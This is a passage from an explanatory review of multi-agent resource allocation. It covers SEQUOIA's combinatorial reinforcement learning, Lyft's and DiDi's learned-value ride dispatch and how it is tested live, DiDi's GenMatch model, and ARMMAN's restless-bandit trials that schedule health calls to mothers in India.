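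*Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions for Coupled Restless Bandits* (Xu, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate scores with a neural network that estimates the Q-value of a joint action in a joint state. The method, SEQUOIA, handles problems where an action can affect several agents at once, or where the feasible actions have a structure, such as paths through a network. At each step, it searches for the feasible action with the highest estimate by solving a mixed-integer program that contains the whole neural network.

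Xu and colleagues tested SEQUOIA on four kinds of problem, which involved multiple interventions, path constraints, matching and capacity limits. It did 24.8% better on average than existing methods. None of those methods could both plan ahead and search the joint actions, so the average doesn't separate the effect of better values from that of better search. It also doesn't show how far SEQUOIA is from the optimum, because the other methods are heuristics too. At every step, SEQUOIA solves an optimization program that contains a neural network, which takes much more computation than adding up separate scores.

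### Typical gaps and chosen instances

Simulated losses are usually far smaller than the worst-case bounds, as a small example illustrates. Suppose two agents each take one of two items, and all four values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. Awarding the most valuable agent-item pair first earns an average of 8 from that award and 4 from the other, or 12 in total. The best matching averages 12.33, so this method loses 2.7% on average, although it can lose almost half the optimum in the worst case.

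The same coordinator can look nearly optimal or clearly deficient, depending on how often the test instances include complements. If one instance in ten is replaced by the earlier example, the average loss over all instances rises from 2.7% to about 11%. In that example, patient P needs both the scanner and the technician, and single-item bids earn 0.02 out of a possible 10.

The studies differ in these choices. Bundle bids help robots more when capacity is limited, simple rules work better in the hospital when there are more types of equipment, and correcting the vehicles' forecasts helps more when requests are scarce. A result from one setting therefore applies only to problems with similar competition and similar interactions between items.

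Exact optima are mostly limited to small problems, such as Singh and Cohn's two-task grid or the tables with four patients. Permanent allocation is an exception because the mixed-integer program can solve large instances. For larger problems with repeated allocation, comparisons can use an upper bound instead of the optimum.

A simulation also tests a coordinator under its designer's assumptions. In the hospital simulation, patients' health followed the same probabilities that their MDPs used, so only the estimates of access could be wrong. The taxi studies used real requests, but the recorded passengers could not cancel after a long wait or stop using the service after a bad trip.

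## Evidence from live services

DiDi and Lyft match waiting passengers with free drivers every few seconds. Both have tested new coordinators on live traffic, where drivers can refuse orders and passengers can cancel. ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, has tested a restless bandit that schedules phone calls to mothers.

### Drivers as Markov decision processes

Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) describe how Lyft models each driver as an MDP in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*. The state consists of the driver's location, the time, and local supply and demand. The driver either serves a request, which pays a fare and moves the driver to the destination, or stays idle for a while. Requests are the items, and each can go to at most one driver. All drivers follow the same MDP, so a single value function covers the whole fleet.

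Once the orders are assigned, each driver's movements are roughly independent of the others', as a composite MDP requires. But the feasible joint actions depend on who is waiting, and a rainstorm changes every nearby driver's prospects at once. Drivers also affect each other's later earnings. If thirty drivers go to an airport that has work for ten, each can expect to earn less than a driver who went there alone. Adding up the drivers' separate values is therefore an approximation, and Chen and Peng use ride-hailing as an example of this.

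### One dispatch cycle

Lyft's value function V(s) estimates what a free driver in state s will earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of that place and time is $225. Each cycle has three steps:

1. **Score the pairs.** The score of a driver-order pair is r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s)). Here r is the expected fare, p the probability of cancellation, d the trip's duration and s′ the driver's state at the destination.
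2. **Match.** The Hungarian method, or a similar one, finds the matching with the highest total score.
3. **Update the values.** For each matched driver, V(s) moves a small fraction of the way towards r + γᵈV(s′). For an idle driver, the fare is zero and the value decays slightly.

Suppose a free driver is downtown, where the value is 30, and there is no discounting or cancellation. A trip to a suburb pays 24 and ends where the value is 18, so it scores 24 + 18 − 30 = 12. A trip to the airport pays 20 but ends where the value is 36, so it scores 26. If the driver takes the airport trip and the update fraction is 0.1, the downtown value rises to 32.6.

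In this simplified form, the score is a term for the order, r + V(s′), minus a term for the driver, V(s). Swapping orders between two drivers then leaves the total score unchanged, so the values determine only which orders to serve and which drivers to use. Which driver gets which order still matters because a driver farther from the pickup takes longer to arrive, and the passenger may give up.

As in the ride-pooling simulations, the values come from trips that the coordinator actually assigned, so they reflect average competition. They also adapt quickly. In Miami, driver values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and the gap closed within days. But the airport's value falls only after drivers have waited there without work, not while the matching is sending more drivers there.

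*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes DiDi's dispatcher, which follows the same cycle with some changes. Collecting the outcome of every order in real time was impractical, so the system updates values before it knows whether a trip will be completed, using the predicted probability that it will. If that probability were 80%, the downtown driver's target would be 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 30 = 50.8 instead of 56.

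DiDi's score also differs from Lyft's. DiDi rescales the fare, the change in location value and penalties such as pickup distance to numbers between 0 and 1, weights them, and multiplies the result by the completion probability. It tunes the weights in simulation. The score is therefore no longer an estimate of money, and the quality of even an exact matching depends on how well the weights are tuned.

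### Why live tests alternate between policies

Randomly assigning passengers to the old or new coordinator would give misleading results, because both groups draw on the same drivers. Suppose two groups of 60 passengers share 100 drivers, and the new coordinator merely claims drivers sooner. It serves all 60 of its passengers and leaves 40 drivers for the other group. The test would show a 50% gain, although the total is 100 trips under either coordinator. The test can also understate a gain if the new coordinator spreads drivers around the city more evenly, because passengers in the control group benefit too.

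Lyft therefore switched whole regions between the two policies. In a simplified version of its design, each odd hour in a region gets a policy at random and the next hour gets the other. The assignments are reversed the following week, so over the two weeks each policy runs once in every hour of the week.

The effects of one policy can carry over into the next period. Lyft found that most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, because the new policy could move drivers only by giving them trips. To measure the settled effect, Lyft needed periods longer than four hours, and it discarded data from just before and after each switch. Longer periods give fewer observations per week, so the test took a month.

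DiDi's tests used shorter periods. *EXHOLD* (2026) describes a system that decides when to delay a match in the hope of a better one, and its test switched between treatment and control every 30 minutes. Short periods can completely hide slow effects. Suppose a policy's benefit comes only from where drivers end up, builds up steadily over two hours and fades at the same rate. If treatment and control strictly alternate every hour, the benefit rises during each treatment hour and falls back during each control hour. The average benefit is then the same in both, so the test shows no difference.

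### Gains at Lyft and DiDi

Lyft ran its test in all its markets in 2021. With the learned values, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Lyft provides hundreds of millions of trips a year, so this is on the order of ten cents a trip.

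The baseline was Lyft's existing coordinator, which already matched drivers and passengers in batches using scores the company had refined for years. Both policies chose the pairs jointly, so the gain came from better estimates of the future.

Sending the nearest driver immediately would have been a weaker baseline. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, driver B is two minutes from a passenger and driver A is three minutes away. A minute later, a second passenger appears, ten minutes from A and five from B. If B has already been sent to the first passenger, A must take the second, and the pickups take 12 minutes in total. Waiting for both requests before matching allows A to take the first passenger and B the second, which cuts the total to 8 minutes. Comparing a coordinator with either baseline does not measure how far it is from the optimum, because in a live market nobody knows which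 orders would have arrived under a better policy.

In live tests in several cities, DiDi's dispatcher raised total driver income by over 1.3% compared with the control policy. After DiDi made the system its main dispatcher in a major international market, a statistical analysis found improvements of up to 5.3% in the main performance measures. The full launch left no control group, so that figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the system.

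### Replacing the separate stages with one model

Many dispatch systems first predict whether the driver will accept and whether either side will cancel, then combine the predictions into a score with a hand-written formula, and finally solve the matching. Better predictions need not give a better final assignment, because each stage has its own objective. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced all three stages at DiDi with one neural network that takes the whole batch as input and outputs the assignment.

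GenMatch picks one driver-order pair at a time. After each pick, it removes every other pair with that driver or order and recalculates the remaining scores. This resembles a sequential auction with new bids after each sale, except that all the bids come from one model. GenMatch learned from past batches by predicting the pairs that had ended in completed trips, with those pairs shown in random order.

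The live test ran for 14 days in three cities, each with between about 300 and 700 drivers online per day, and switched between methods every hour. The baseline was DiDi's production system with exact matching. The test also included a version that kept the old formula and exact matching but used GenMatch's predictions.

| Change from the production system | New predictions only | Full GenMatch |
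|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that drivers accepted | +0.77% | +2.26% |
| Share of orders completed | +1.93% | +3.86% |
| Value of completed trips | +1.49% | +2.97% |
| Average pickup time | −4.85% | −1.84% |

Better predictions alone therefore gave about half the gain in completed trips and cut pickup time more than the full model did. The rest of the gain in trips came from replacing the formula and the solver together, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

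Liu and colleagues also replayed past traffic in a simulator. When they kept the production scores but repeatedly chose the best remaining pair instead of the best overall matching, the completion ratio fell by 1.3% to 2.4%. Because the scores were held fixed, this drop directly measures the benefit of choosing pairs jointly.

In another simulated test, giving GenMatch's initial scores to an exact matching solver lowered the completion ratio by 1.2% to 3.1% compared with the full model. This doesn't show that picking pairs in sequence is better than exact matching, because the network had learned scores for choosing the next pair, not for summing over a whole assignment.

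GenMatch assigns one batch at a time, and an estimate of future value is only one of its inputs. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach* that solving every batch almost perfectly does not guarantee the best total over many batches.

### Health calls in India

ARMMAN sends automated voice messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and staff can phone only a few each week to encourage them. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, modelled each mother as an MDP with two states, engaged and not engaged. A mother is engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each engaged week earns a reward of 1, and the staff call the mothers with the highest Whittle indices.

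The indices require transition probabilities, but there were too few past calls to estimate these for each mother. The researchers instead grouped 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed when they received no calls. They then used registration details such as age and income to assign new mothers to these clusters. The index depends only on a mother's cluster and current state, so the ranking had at most 80 distinct values.

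The trial began in April 2021 and randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups. Each week for seven weeks, staff called about 225 mothers from one group, chosen by index, and about 225 from another, chosen by date of enrolment. The third group got no such calls. The outcome was the total number of engagement drops. A mother who was engaged at the start and then stopped listening for five weeks counted as five drops.

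| Group | Engagement drops | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No calls from staff | 1,944 | |
| Calls by enrolment date | 1,843 | 5% |
| Calls by Whittle index | 1,322 | 32% |

The index group did better than the group without calls (p = 0.044), but it was less certain that it did better than the group given calls by enrolment date (p = 0.098). The index group gained about 0.4 engaged weeks per call.

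The trial doesn't show that the benefit came from planning ahead. In the first week, all the index group's calls went to mothers who weren't listening, compared with 64% in the enrolment-date group. A simpler rule that called the non-listeners most likely to respond might have done as well. The live trial didn't include a rule that looked only one week ahead, though such a rule did worse than random calls in a simulated example designed to be hard for it.

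*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports two later trials, run in 2022 with 44,000 and 15,000 mothers, in which the reduction was not significant. The smaller one had the most accurate predictions of the three trials on average, yet it did worse than the 2021 trial. Average accuracy is a poor guide here because prediction errors affect the calls only when they change who is near the top of the ranking.

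Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe a trial with 9,000 mothers in three equal groups. Two of the groups each received a total of 300 calls a week for six weeks, with mothers ranked by Whittle index. The first group's ranking used a neural network trained to predict the mothers' behaviour as accurately as possible, while the second group's used the same kind of network trained to maximize the estimated results of the calls. Engagement drops were 10% lower in the first group and 31% lower in the second than in the third group, which received no calls. The first two groups had the same ranking rule and number of calls, so the difference between them came from the inputs to the index.

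ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022, and it has reached more than 350,000 mothers. In a later survey, mothers whom staff had called were more likely to be taking calcium after delivery than similar mothers in a control group, with average scores of 0.31 and 0.24 (p = 0.041). The evidence of a difference in iron tablet use was weaker (p = 0.098).

ARMMAN could randomize individual mothers because each group had its own allotment of calls. Within a group, however, whether staff call a mother also depends on the other mothers' indices. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* that standard significance tests may therefore be invalid. They compare the mothers whom staff called with the control-group mothers whom the same ranking would have chosen, which usually more than halved the width of the confidence intervals.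 Their reanalysis of the 9,000-mother trial supported its earlier conclusions.

### Why services use matching instead of bundles

Health calls are identical, and each mother needs at most one a week, so ranking the mothers is enough to allocate the calls. Ride-hailing orders differ, but a car that carries one party at a time can serve only one order at once. Matching cars to orders represents that limit exactly, which is reason enough to use it for a single batch of private rides.

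The reason is weaker when trips are linked. Lyft often assigns a driver's next ride before the current one ends, and it offers scheduled rides. Suppose a trip from downtown to a distant suburb pays 15, and someone there has booked a trip back downtown for 25. With values of 30 downtown and 10 in the suburb, the outward trip scores 15 + 10 − 30 = −5, so matching leaves it unserved. The suburb's learned value is an average and doesn't include this booking. Ignoring travel time, the two trips together are worth 15 + 25 = 40, because the driver ends up back downtown. Shared rides also create bundles, but Azagirre and colleagues leave shared rides out of the matching problem they present, for simplicity.

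Computing time restricts bundle bidding but doesn't rule it out. GenMatch accepts up to 500 orders and 500 drivers in a batch, and at most 10,000 feasible driver-order pairs. Allowing every driver to bid on every pair of orders would give about 62 million bids in a full batch. But most of those bids would be impossible or impractical, and the ride-pooling simulations described earlier listed only the feasible groups of passengers.

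None of these live tests compared single-order matching with bundle bids, so they don't show how much bundles would add. A company could measure this by keeping its location values and alternating between matching single orders and solving an integer program that also accepts bids on linked trips. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026) uses simulations to study another alternative to exclusive matching.
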